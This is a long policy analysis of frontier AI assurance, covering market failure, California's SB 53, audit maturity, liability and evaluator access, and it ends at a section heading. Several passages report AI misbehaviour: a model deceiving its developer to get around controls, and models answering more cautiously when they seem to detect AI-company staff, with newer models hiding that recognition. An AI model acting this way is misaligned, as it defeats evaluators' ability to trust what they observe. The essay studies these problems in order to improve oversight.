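Customers might not solve the problem of cheating by paying more for safer models. The economist George Akerlof explained why in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), a paper about used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers don't, so buyers will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, which lowers the average quality of the remaining cars, and the price falls again.

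With AI, the developer chooses how good the product will be. Suppose careful safety work costs a developer $20 per customer, and customers would pay $150 for a careful developer's model and $120 for a careless one's. If customers can't tell which is which, and half the developers are careful, they will pay about $135 for either. The careful developer has $115 left after paying for safety work, while the careless one keeps all $135. Careful developers therefore have a reason to stop doing the safety work, and if they all stop, customers will pay only $120. No developer then does the work, even though it costs $20 per customer and is worth $30 to each of them.

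Papakonstantinou and colleagues apply Akerlof's argument to AI in their paper, which the Digital Trust Council published in July 2026. They argue that safety teams and red-teaming cost money, but consumers and investors can't see the results and so discount every company's claims equally. They cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Although the sample is small, the findings fit the argument.

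Voluntary disclosure doesn't solve this. A company that documents its model's weaknesses gives useful material to regulators, competitors and people who want to sue it, while a rival that publishes little avoids those risks. Customers also can't verify what either company publishes. The paper proposes independent certification based on how systems perform in the real world, including evidence that they do some good. Certifiers of frontier models would first have to overcome the limits of testing, because customers would be no better informed by a certificate that careless developers could also get.

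Akerlof's argument fits some AI risks better than others. He noted that brand names and guarantees can reassure buyers, and frontier developers are well known and sell to the same customers every month. If a model often invents legal cases, lawyers will find out and cancel. Reputation works poorly for faults that are rare or hidden, which include the most dangerous ones. The argument also assumes that buyers want the quality they can't see. When a model attacks a company that isn't a customer, the developer's customers may lose nothing, so they might not pay to prevent the attack even if they were perfectly informed. Certification can help buyers choose the safety they want for themselves, but protecting outsiders also requires rules or liability.

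### California's "trust but verify" law

"Trust, but verify" is a Russian proverb that Ronald Reagan liked to quote when negotiating arms control with the Soviet Union. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adopted it as a principle for AI, and California tried to apply it that September by enacting SB 53.

The Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others, published in November 2026, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Lawmakers who act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. It entrusts companies, which have much of the expertise, with designing their own safety practices and disclosing the evidence behind them, and it is meant to enable government bodies to verify the companies' claims.

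The act's main duties apply to developers with annual revenues above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These duties concern catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The table is based on the text of the act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws.

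| Subject | What the company decides | What the state or the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The danger thresholds, the safeguards and how to use outside assessors | The published framework, and any material change with a justification within 30 days |
| Release of a model | Which tests to run, and whether the results are good enough | A public summary of the risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders took part |
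| Internal use | How to assess the risk, and a different reporting schedule if it is reasonable | A confidential summary for the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months |
| Incidents | Initially, whether an event meets the legal definition | A report to that office within 15 days, or a warning to the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Secrets | What to redact for reasons such as trade secrets or security | A description of the redactions and the reasons for them |

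*SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, says the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. A company must explain how it manages catastrophic risk and then do what it said. This makes a vague framework safer for the company than a precise one, because it contains fewer commitments that the company could break.

The law does make trust somewhat more stable. New management can weaken the framework, but it can't do so quietly. Because every large developer has to publish, a candid company is also less likely to lose out to a silent one. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that often favours light regulation, makes the related argument in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

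The verification is much weaker. The act doesn't authorise any agency to inspect a company, test its models or demand the full assessment behind a summary. According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), an earlier version would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 to report on whether they had kept to their own safety protocols, and to send the Attorney General a summary. Legislators removed that requirement to meet opponents' concerns, and cut the maximum penalty per violation from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

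The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the act provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state would have to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The act protects whistleblowers, but mainly employees who work on the risks of critical safety incidents, and legislators removed contractors from the bill. A company could publish an excellent framework, ignore it, and go undetected as long as those employees kept quiet.

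California's rules on reporting incidents also leave a large gap. For most types of incident, a company has to report only if someone died or was injured, or if the harm was catastrophic. The intrusions of 2026 caused no known deaths or injuries. They would count only under a narrower provision, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, but excludes behaviour that a test was designed to bring out. The developers could plausibly have concluded that California did not require them to report any of the intrusions.

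The Carnegie report calls SB 53 a critical first step and says California still needs to strengthen the supply of people and organisations able to evaluate models, ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research. The report comes from people close to the subject. Since working on it, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has moved to the Office of Emergency Services, and one adviser has joined OpenAI. The report is more positive than ARI about how far the act lets the state verify companies' claims.

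California has begun to address the shortage of assessors with two new laws. SB 813 provides for independent verification organisations, private assessors that the state approves to check AI systems. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, points out that neither law requires developers to have an audit. The state has until May 2027 to decide how it will approve the assessors, and the register starts in 2029.

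Eight days after the Carnegie report, the state published recommendations that go much further. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes a regime in which the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing and verification during training, development and use. The state could also order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency and limit recursive self-improvement. Companies would lose much of the discretion SB 53 leaves them, and the regime would depend less on trust in developers and more on trust in the state and its assessors. These are proposals to the legislature. Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the January after they pass, so without a special procedure a law passed in 2027 would start in 2028.

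## The argument that assurance must come first

California chose to trust developers before it had assessors who could verify what they disclosed. The case that this is the wrong order has five premises:

1. Trust in frontier developers is stable only if it is warranted, meaning that people have good grounds for it.
2. People outside these companies can't check the companies for themselves.
3. Rules alone don't show that the companies keep them.
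4. Only mature assurance can supply the missing grounds.
5. The assurance now available for frontier AI is not mature.

If all five are true, a stable regime built on trust has to wait until assurance matures. How much this requires depends on what "mature" means and what has to wait.

### What makes assurance mature

Assurance is mature when it meets six conditions: agreed criteria, valid methods, enough access, independent assessors, enough capacity, and consequences for bad assessments. Suppose a company claims that its AI agents can't reach the open internet while it tests them, and an assessor sets out to check.

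The assessor first needs criteria that other people accept. Saying an agent "can't" get out might mean that none has so far, or that a skilled attacker given a month couldn't find a way. If each assessor can choose the meaning, the company can pick the assessor whose definition is easiest to meet. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI.

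A valid method measures what it is supposed to measure, under conditions like those of real use. If the agents in the test never try to get out, assessors learn little about the barrier. Brundage and colleagues suggest that assessors write down what they will measure and the pass marks before they see any results, so that they can't adjust the standard to fit the outcome. They also suggest planting marker data in private test sets to help assessors find out later whether a developer trained a model on the questions.

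The assessor must also see the actual test machines, the network settings and the records of past runs, because with partial access the company chooses the evidence. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues propose that the assessor draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

Independence matters because an assessor who needs the company's next contract has a reason to stop looking for problems early. Independence also affects whether people believe the result. Nguyen argued in his September article for the Council on Foreign Relations that, without independent funding and guaranteed access, the public and American allies won't regard evaluators as legitimate, however good everyone's intentions are. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society groups together, asks policymakers for ways to establish "justified trust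 in AI assurers".

Capacity means having enough qualified people to do audits properly. Brundage and colleagues warn that demanding more audits than assessors can carry out encourages them to cut corners. Spare capacity also lets a second team examine the same evidence, which is one of the few ways to find out whether the first team was right.

The last condition is that careless assessors face penalties. Otherwise they can undercut careful ones, much as careless developers can in Akerlof's argument. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the auditors of listed companies, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI that could take away an auditor's accreditation. Penalties can also be too heavy. Auditors are much smaller than the companies they examine, and if one mistake could put them out of business, they might refuse to assess the most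 dangerous systems.

Failing one condition can undo the benefit of the others. An honest team with complete access and a bad test will still give the wrong answer. *Three questions to ask before you trust an AI safety claim* offers a shorter checklist of who checked, what the check can prove and what it covers. Those questions are good for a busy reader, but satisfactory answers to all three may not show whether the checker had anything to lose by being wrong.

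### Warrant, durability and permission

People who say that assurance must come first may mean any of three things.

| Conclusion | What has to wait for mature assurance | What the argument needs besides the five premises |
|---|---|---|
| Warrant | Outsiders' good grounds for trusting a developer | Nothing |
| Durability | A trust-based regime that can survive incidents, new managers and cheating | Assurance that continues, and people who act on it |
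| Permission | Building or releasing a system | Possible harm too severe or irreversible to risk without assurance |

Brundage and colleagues argue for the warrant conclusion. They want to give outsiders, including strong sceptics, "justified confidence" that companies are developing AI safely. They write that no mechanism exists today for confirming with confidence that companies' safety claims are accurate. People must therefore take the companies at their word or rely on poor signals, such as how trustworthy the executives seem. They recommend starting with the limited audits that are already possible. They want auditing to mature "alongside AI development", and don't infer that development should stop in the meantime.

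The durability conclusion is about whether trust lasts. One good audit may give people grounds for trusting a company this month, but those grounds weaken when the company changes its model or its managers. The strongest recent case for building the checks first is in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a regulatory proposal by OpenAI. The proposal was much more specific about preemption, which would let federal law override state laws, than about measurement methods, danger thresholds and the institutions that would do the assessing. The critique describes these as the parts "on which everything else depends", and finds that most of what would make the regime work doesn't exist yet. Under such a plan, states would give up their own laws and rely on checks that had not yet been built.

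Nguyen makes a commercial argument in *Assuring Intelligence*. He calls trust "infrastructure" and argues that AI products without assurance eventually reach a limit on customer adoption. His example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that manages email and calendars. It spread rapidly in January 2026, but researchers found serious security flaws within days, and some businesses banned it. One product is weak evidence for a general rule, especially since AI that nobody has thoroughly audited already informs decisions affecting billions of people. Nguyen's claim is more plausible for hospitals and banks, which have to justify their purchases to regulators and boards.

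Supporters of requiring permission disagree about what should need it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would start with technical testing. In a June 2026 essay, he compared frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and proposed regulating them the way the FAA regulates aviation. The mandatory tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

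*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would apply the requirement earlier, to training. Companies would first have to notify the government of large training runs, then perhaps submit a safety case, and eventually perhaps get approval. If regulators can't be assured that the risks are low enough, "these training runs should not be run".

The best-known demand of this kind is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank, launched in October 2025. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and control it, and until the project had "strong public buy-in". It would not affect most present-day AI, but it is far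 stricter than Amodei's proposal for the systems it covers.

Scientific consensus differs from mature assurance, and the signatories would need assurance as well as consensus before they could rely on a particular company's system. Scientists might agree on how to build a controllable superintelligence, but a company might then fail to follow their method. Even excellent assessors might correctly report that nobody knew of a safe method.

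### Why permission needs a further premise

A lack of good grounds for trusting something doesn't by itself justify banning it. People are allowed to buy an untested brand of umbrella because the worst likely result is that they get wet. The conclusion about permission needs a premise about harm, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell supplied when he signed the Statement. Its launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Chase Hardin, 2026), quotes him as saying that the Statement simply asks for adequate safety measures because the technology, according to its developers, has a significant chance of causing human extinction.

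Simple arithmetic shows how much the size of the harm matters. Suppose that waiting a year for better assurance would cost society B, the benefits it would have had from the system in that year. The system has a probability p of causing harm H, and the better assurance would catch the danger with probability q. Waiting then prevents an expected harm of p × q × H, and is worthwhile if

p × q × H > B.

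If p is 1% and q is 80%, the harm must be more than 125 times the year's benefits to justify waiting. An office assistant that garbles some spreadsheets would do far less harm than that, but a model that helped someone start a pandemic might do more. Irreversibility matters because, when people can notice a harm and stop it, H includes only the damage done before they stop it. Some people would reject this way of deciding altogether, since the people who bear the risk may not be the ones who benefit.

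By the same formula, if a year's delay would leave assessors no better at catching the danger, q is close to zero and the delay achieves almost nothing. Anyone who wants to wait should therefore be able to explain how assurance will improve in the meantime. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* applies a similar test to developers' plans, and one developer scored 0%. To score well, a company must state at what level of risk it will need assurance processes, why it expects to have them by then, and which technical milestones it must reach first.

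Companies have also released models with stricter safeguards instead of waiting or going ahead as usual. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had dangerous knowledge about weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 Thinking, although it had no definitive evidence that they were dangerous. In effect, both companies treated the models as if they had dangerous abilities. This reduces the need for assurance about a model's abilities but increases the need for assurance about its safeguards, and in both cases the company itself decided that the safeguards were good enough.

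### Trust without audits

People trust many things that nobody has audited, and they are often right to. A car owner may have used the same mechanic for ten years without ever asking to see a certificate. The owner still has good grounds for trust, because it is the same mechanic each time, any mistakes would soon have shown up, and the owner would have suffered from them. The example therefore fits the premise that stable trust must be warranted, even though it seems to count against it.

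A frontier developer's customers have weaker grounds for trust than someone whose mechanic has done good work for ten years. A model's worst faults may be rare or hidden, and they may harm people who have never used it. The company may also replace the model within months, which leaves customers little time to learn how reliable it is.

Still, people can often judge an AI's work for themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot to correct the grammar in a letter can read the result before sending it, and doesn't need to wait for an auditor. The argument that assurance must come first applies to claims that people can't test by using the product.

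### What outsiders can find out alone

The premise that outsiders can't check developers for themselves is also too broad. Anyone can test a public chatbot, researchers can examine the internals of an open-weight model, and a large bank can run its own trials before it buys.

Brundage and colleagues expect information from inside the companies to become more important. Companies are likely to keep some models internal, withhold details that could help attackers, and build systems from several interacting models. Such systems are harder to understand from their final answers.

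Open weights solve only part of this problem. They let outsiders study the released model, but not the developer's unreleased models or how its managers decide what is safe.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they selected. "Entirely" is too strong, because the British and American government institutes also test frontier models. But even the British institute, AISI, relies on developers to let it switch off their filters. Without a company's help, outsiders can learn a good deal about a public model but very little about the company itself.

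### Rules with penalties

A severe penalty is evidence that companies keep a rule only if they are likely enough to get caught breaking it. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. If the state had a 5% chance of discovering a violation, the expected penalty would be at most $50,000, a sixth of the lowest estimate that Brundage and colleagues give for their most basic audit. A company that cared only about money would break the rule whenever compliance cost more than $50,000.

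Raising the penalty to $100 million would change this calculation, but a company can't report what it doesn't know. Anthropic didn't find a January intrusion until August, and no fine would have made its earlier statements accurate. A large fine can give a company a reason to search harder or to pay someone else to search, so penalties and assurance work better together than either does alone.

### Liability, insurance and reputation

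A more radical alternative is to make developers pay for the damage their models cause. They would then have a financial reason to prevent it, and outsiders might not need to inspect their records. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* recommends mandatory liability insurance instead of private assessors whom developers choose and pay. Insurers would lose their own money if they underestimated a developer's risk, whereas assessors might gain clients by being lenient.

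But a victim usually has to show whose model caused the harm, and the evidence may be in the developer's files. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) proposes to reverse this burden. A developer that kept its practices secret would have to show that its model had not caused a reported harm, while a developer that registered its practices with a public authority would be assessed against a recognised standard. This would give companies a good reason to disclose their practices to assessors.

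Liability is also a weaker deterrent when the damage exceeds the company's wealth. A company worth $500 billion that caused $2 trillion of damage could pay for only a quarter of it, so it would have too little reason to prevent the rest. If the disaster killed millions of people, compensation could not make up for their deaths.

Insurance has a similar limit. Some insurers have begun to exclude harms caused by AI, and Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work better for the everyday risks of using AI than for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Insurers also need to know what they are insuring, and audits would be one of their main sources of information. Where insurance worked, it would probably increase demand for assurance.

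Reputation is least effective as a check on developers where faults are hidden or harm outsiders, and some developers have little commercial reputation to lose. Brundage and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence, which has not made selling products a priority and so has few if any customers who could punish it.

The premise that only mature assurance can close the gap is therefore too strong for ordinary losses, where courts, insurers and unhappy customers can do much to close it. The premise is much more convincing for rare disasters and for faults that nobody outside the company would notice.

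### Disputes about values

Even perfect assurance would leave some disagreements unresolved. In a comment on *What if the hardest disagreements around frontier AI are not technical*, from Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, a reader asks whether the real bottleneck might be legitimacy. The reader compares this to democracies, which can fall into crisis even when officials can count the votes, because some groups no longer trust the institutions that run the election.

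An auditor with good methods might be able to determine whether the chance of mass death is nearer one in a million or one in a hundred. Many people who would accept the first risk in exchange for faster medical research would refuse the second, so some apparent disputes about values would shrink if both sides believed the same estimate. Other disputes would remain, because an auditor can't determine whether faster research is worth even the smaller risk, or who has the right to decide for everybody else. Mature assurance is therefore not enough for a stable regime, even if it is necessary.

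The Statement on Superintelligence allows for this by requiring public support as well as scientific consensus. The Future of Life Institute launched it alongside a poll in which 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, so a poll from a neutral organisation would be better evidence. But the signatories were right to treat public consent and safety as separate questions.

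Assessors also need legitimacy. Nguyen observes that China's state certification of AI models gives companies a clear route to market at home, but buyers in Europe can't justify a purchase with a certificate that their own stakeholders don't recognise, even if the tests behind it are excellent. A global regime would need assessors whom people with different loyalties could accept.

### Maturity by degree and by claim

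The premise that assurance is immature might be true for some claims and false for others, because assurance need not mature for every purpose at once. Assessors may already be able to establish that a company followed its release procedure, while nobody can yet establish that a frontier model has no hidden objective.

The argument is better when it takes this into account. Trust in each claim should wait for assurance that is strong enough, given how bad it would be if the claim were false. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels that follow the same idea. They accept lighter audits where mistakes would do little damage, and expect the standard to rise as models become more capable.

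When assessors examine claims one at a time, a developer could obtain excellent assurance for several easy claims, advertise it, and let customers assume that the difficult ones were fine too. Somebody other than the developer should therefore decide which claims matter.

Assurance can also lose its maturity. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. A method that was good enough for last year's models may miss something important in this year's, even if the assessors are as skilled and independent as before.

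### Whether assurance can mature only through use

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who contributed to the government's AI Action Plan, makes the most serious objection to waiting. "You cannot purely think your way to safety," he wrote in mid-2026 in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. He argues that nobody could have invented the cybersecurity profession when software was new, because people first had to see how software failed. If assurance can mature only as AI is used, requiring mature assurance before use would prevent both.

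Ball's example is Fable, which Anthropic had released with very tight restrictions. He thinks the caution was probably sensible, but that Anthropic would have learned from large-scale use which restrictions it could safely relax. The government then withdrew public access over security fears. By his account, officials had no standard for deciding when such a model was safe enough, so they would have to refuse every request until they wrote one. Ball was not neutral, since he was about to join OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 the government had also restricted. But his account shows how requiring permission can go wrong when nobody has yet agreed on the criteria for granting it.

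Ball's point applies to some of the six conditions more than others. Assessors need experience of real use to find out whether their criteria are sensible and their tests predict anything. But they can work with existing models and companies to get access to records, become financially independent, train more staff and face penalties for bad work, without a new model on the market. A developer that says assurance can only come from experience may be right about the tests, but that doesn't justify denying auditors access.

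Learning from use also exposes people to risks they may not have agreed to. *The Conscience Fallacy* objects that when testing before release misses something, the public become the subjects of an experiment. Medical researchers experiment on people too, but they ask for consent, start with small groups and stop if too many patients are harmed. People learn little from an uncontrolled release unless somebody records the failures and works out their causes, which requires some of the same skills and access as assurance.

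Ball still sees a role for assurance. He asks how anyone can know that companies follow their own safety frameworks, and proposes that private auditors, licensed by the government, check. He even suggests that the government could require the largest developers to get certificates from these auditors in order to operate. He is also one of the many co-authors of *Frontier AI Auditing*, though he may not endorse every claim in it. His objection doesn't undermine the conclusion about warrant, because the need to learn about a system from experience is no reason to trust it before we have that experience.

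It does change the conclusion about durability. Ball would begin by auditing companies against their own frameworks, which he admits is a weakness, and expects auditors to develop better standards over a few years. The Carnegie report similarly describes SB 53 as a start that later rules can build on. If this is right, a regime can start before assurance is mature and become stable later. Until then, people should treat it as provisional and avoid commitments that would be hard to reverse if the checks turned out badly.

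Ball's argument weakens the permission conclusion most. It defeats the case for a general ban on releasing frontier models until assurance is mature, because such a ban would cut off some of the experience that assurance needs. It doesn't defeat the case for a ban limited to systems that might cause an irreversible catastrophe, since people can't learn from a mistake they don't survive. Cybersecurity could develop by trial and error because a hacked company could usually repair its systems and try again.

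Ball answers this too, arguing that restricting powerful AI to a few companies and government agencies is itself dangerous. He thinks bad outcomes are much more likely if only people who already hold great power can use the best models, and a concentration of power might be as hard to reverse as an accident. Someone deciding whether to hold back a system would have to judge which danger was greater. That judgement depends on what the system can do, which is one of the things assurance is supposed to establish.

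## How mature frontier AI assurance is in late 2026

The case for holding a system back until assurance improves depends partly on how far assurance still has to go. Public evidence allows a rough judgement on five of the six conditions for maturity, and for claims about catastrophic risk, the field doesn't yet fully meet any of those five. The sixth condition, independence, depends mostly on who chooses and pays the assessors.

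### Ordinary business uses

Most published figures on AI assurance cover a much wider market than audits of frontier developers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the UK market, which added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It says the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adopting AI come down, which would require growth of about 30% a year. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) gives a similar figure for 2030, but the roadmap's date is 2035.

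These figures include assurance for every kind of AI, and presumably few of the companies could test whether a frontier model helps people make biological weapons. Many claims about business uses of AI are much easier to check. A bank that uses AI to assess loan applications can run it on thousands of old applications and see whether it would have approved the people who repaid. Assessors have no similar record of AI-assisted pandemics to test a frontier model against.

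Even for business uses, assurance is still developing. The roadmap calls the market "nascent but growing" and says third-party firms make up a relatively small part of it and face numerous barriers. In *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*, Pratt reports on a summit in Glasgow that his organisation, Partnership on AI, co-hosted. He says companies using AI seldom hire outsiders to check it. They don't know what regulators expect or what outside assurance could do for them, they worry about exposing proprietary systems, and they know little about the risks of newer AI systems.

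At a workshop during the summit, 52% of attendees named low demand as one of the field's biggest gaps. When asked which remedies looked most promising, 46% of 76 respondents chose legislation and 41% chose more transparency, such as public registers of AI uses. People who attend an assurance workshop are more likely than most to favour laws that would create work for assessors, so the poll is weak evidence that legislation would help. The finding about low demand is more credible because it matches the UK government's account of the market.

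Assessors told Pratt's organisation that monitoring after release is the service clients request least. A company may therefore pay for a thorough check of a customer-service agent, then connect the agent to its refund system a month later without considering whether the check still applies. Pratt warns that agents' mistakes in planning or using tools may go unnoticed. Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* calls current efforts "fragmented and incomplete" and recommends that policymakers give outside assessors better access to systems after release.

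### Criteria

No standard yet defines a rigorous audit of a frontier developer, as Krywko reported in September. Until one does, the obvious starting point for an auditor is the developer's own safety framework, so the quality of those frameworks matters. The most detailed evidence of their quality comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the research group SaferAI.

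SaferAI's researchers scored the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave a framework 0% on a criterion it never mentioned and 100% on one it addressed in an exemplary way. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher scored the sections on identifying, analysing and treating risks, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all the scores for consistency.

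Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, which is the equally weighted average of its scores in the four areas (26%, 21%, 41% and 49%). OpenAI was second with 33%, and Cohere was last with 8%. The median was 18%. A framework that copied the best existing treatment of every criterion would have scored 54%, so most developers could have improved a great deal just by borrowing from their competitors.

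Risk treatment covers what a company will do to keep risks acceptable. Scores for protecting models from theft ranged from 0% to 74%, and scores for preventing misuse ranged from 10% to 40%. Companies scored lowest on "assurance processes", from 0% to 30% with a median of 6%. SaferAI uses this term for measures against losing control of a model, including positive evidence that the model is safe when other protections aren't enough. It doesn't mean outside audits. OpenAI scored highest because it described what such measures should achieve, for instance that a model can't carry out tasks autonomously. However, it set no measurable thresholds.

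Companies also scored poorly on outside checks. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described substantive plans for outsiders to verify their protection against theft, and each scored 25%. For safeguards against misuse, only OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored as high as 25%, and both left themselves free to decide whether to use outside verifiers.

An auditor would find most of these frameworks hard to apply. Eight of the 12 developers scored 10% or less for stating danger thresholds in numbers. Many relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which don't specify how much help is too much. OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement was more precise. A model crosses it if AI produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Auditors would know what to measure, though they might disagree about what counts as a generation.

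OpenAI and Anthropic also adopted clauses that let them judge their safeguards partly by what competitors were doing. Under such a clause, a company could pass an audit it would have failed a year earlier, only because a rival had become less careful.

SaferAI scored what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. Its researchers note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, even though xAI's framework promised to share test results. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic's score is also out of date, because in February 2026 the company replaced the policy that SaferAI had assessed.

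AI Lab Watch, a scorecard of AI companies, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI gave them 20% and 21%. SaferAI attributes such differences to its focus on written commitments, which are more explicit in Meta's framework. Other raters also consider evidence such as safety research and model cards. Both scores for Meta may be reasonable, but there is no agreed standard for judging how seriously the company takes safety.

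The US government has criteria for one kind of danger, cyberattacks, but keeps them secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that set up a classified benchmark for models' cyberattack abilities. The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold and decides which models have reached it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the administration still had not published the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August. It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, since attackers could learn from them and developers could train on them. But when the threshold is secret too, outsiders can't tell what it means for a model to fall below it.

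### Methods

SaferAI's scores help separate what developers have neglected from what nobody knows how to do. A developer that adopted the best existing practice on each criterion would score 75% for governance but only 39% for risk analysis. SaferAI suggests that companies can copy governance practices from older industries, whereas risk analysis for frontier AI may need methods that researchers are still developing. If so, new rules could improve governance quickly but would do less to improve risk analysis.

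Measurement is improving in places. In October, the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes. Scale built it with the US government's testing centre, formerly CAISI and now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%.

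Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but found no such pattern. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. Scale keeps the questions private so developers can't train on them, which makes the scores more trustworthy than those from a public test.

DualChem is useful for comparing models and finding weak safeguards. It gives only indirect evidence on whether a novice could make a chemical weapon with a model's help, because that also depends on what the novice can do in a laboratory. A trial with real novices would give more direct evidence, but would be slower and harder to run safely.

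Slow development is a problem for benchmarks as well. Scale and the government released their first benchmark 20 months after announcing their partnership in February 2025. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, cites AISI's measurements of the longest cybersecurity tasks that frontier models can finish reliably. From late 2024 onwards, the length of those tasks doubled every five months, and most of the newest models were well ahead of that trend. Even at the five-month doubling rate, task length would grow sixteenfold in 20 months. Models' chemistry abilities may advance more slowly, but a benchmark that takes this long to build could be out of date by the time it is released.

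A model may also behave differently depending on who is assessing it. Krywko describes an August experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks but varied the information they had about the person asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to give more cautious answers to employees of AI companies. An assessor working inside a company who appears to be on its staff might therefore see somewhat more cautious behaviour than customers do. The written reasoning of older models sometimes mentioned that they had recognised the person. That of newer models no longer does, so assessors would find the effect harder to notice.

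### Access

Outside evaluators' access has probably improved more than any other condition for assurance in 2026. In SaferAI's study, all 12 developers scored 0% for committing not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised evaluators employee-level access and wide freedom to publish.

Anthropic would keep the right to redact material that is proprietary, legally privileged or sensitive for security, though it could not remove a finding merely for being unfavourable. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that any right to redact defeats the purpose. This seems too strict, since a full report on a model's knowledge of weapons could help someone build a weapon. Chiodo is more persuasive when he says that auditors mainly need access to people, because an auditor with a million documents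 and nobody to explain them may learn as little as one with none.

Government testers also depend on goodwill. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their new models until US agencies had finished their reviews. It wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI.

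The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported on 12 October that the White House had dropped the request. By Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count, AISI regained access after 17 days, which is long enough for a developer to release a model.

AISI could not insist, because it has no legal power to make a company share a model, and Parliament would have to pass a law to give it one. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report from November, lists ten gaps in the UK's approach, including the lack of such powers and the lack of independent verification of safety claims. A new power might not have settled this dispute, since American companies would have had to choose between a British law and a request from their own president's staff, but it would have given them a reason to refuse the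 request.

American agencies don't have guaranteed access either. Under the June executive order, the government asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access to a model that has crossed the classified threshold, before the first "trusted partners" receive it. Thirty days may be enough for an AAL-1 audit, the lightest kind, but an AAL-2 audit takes months.

### Capacity

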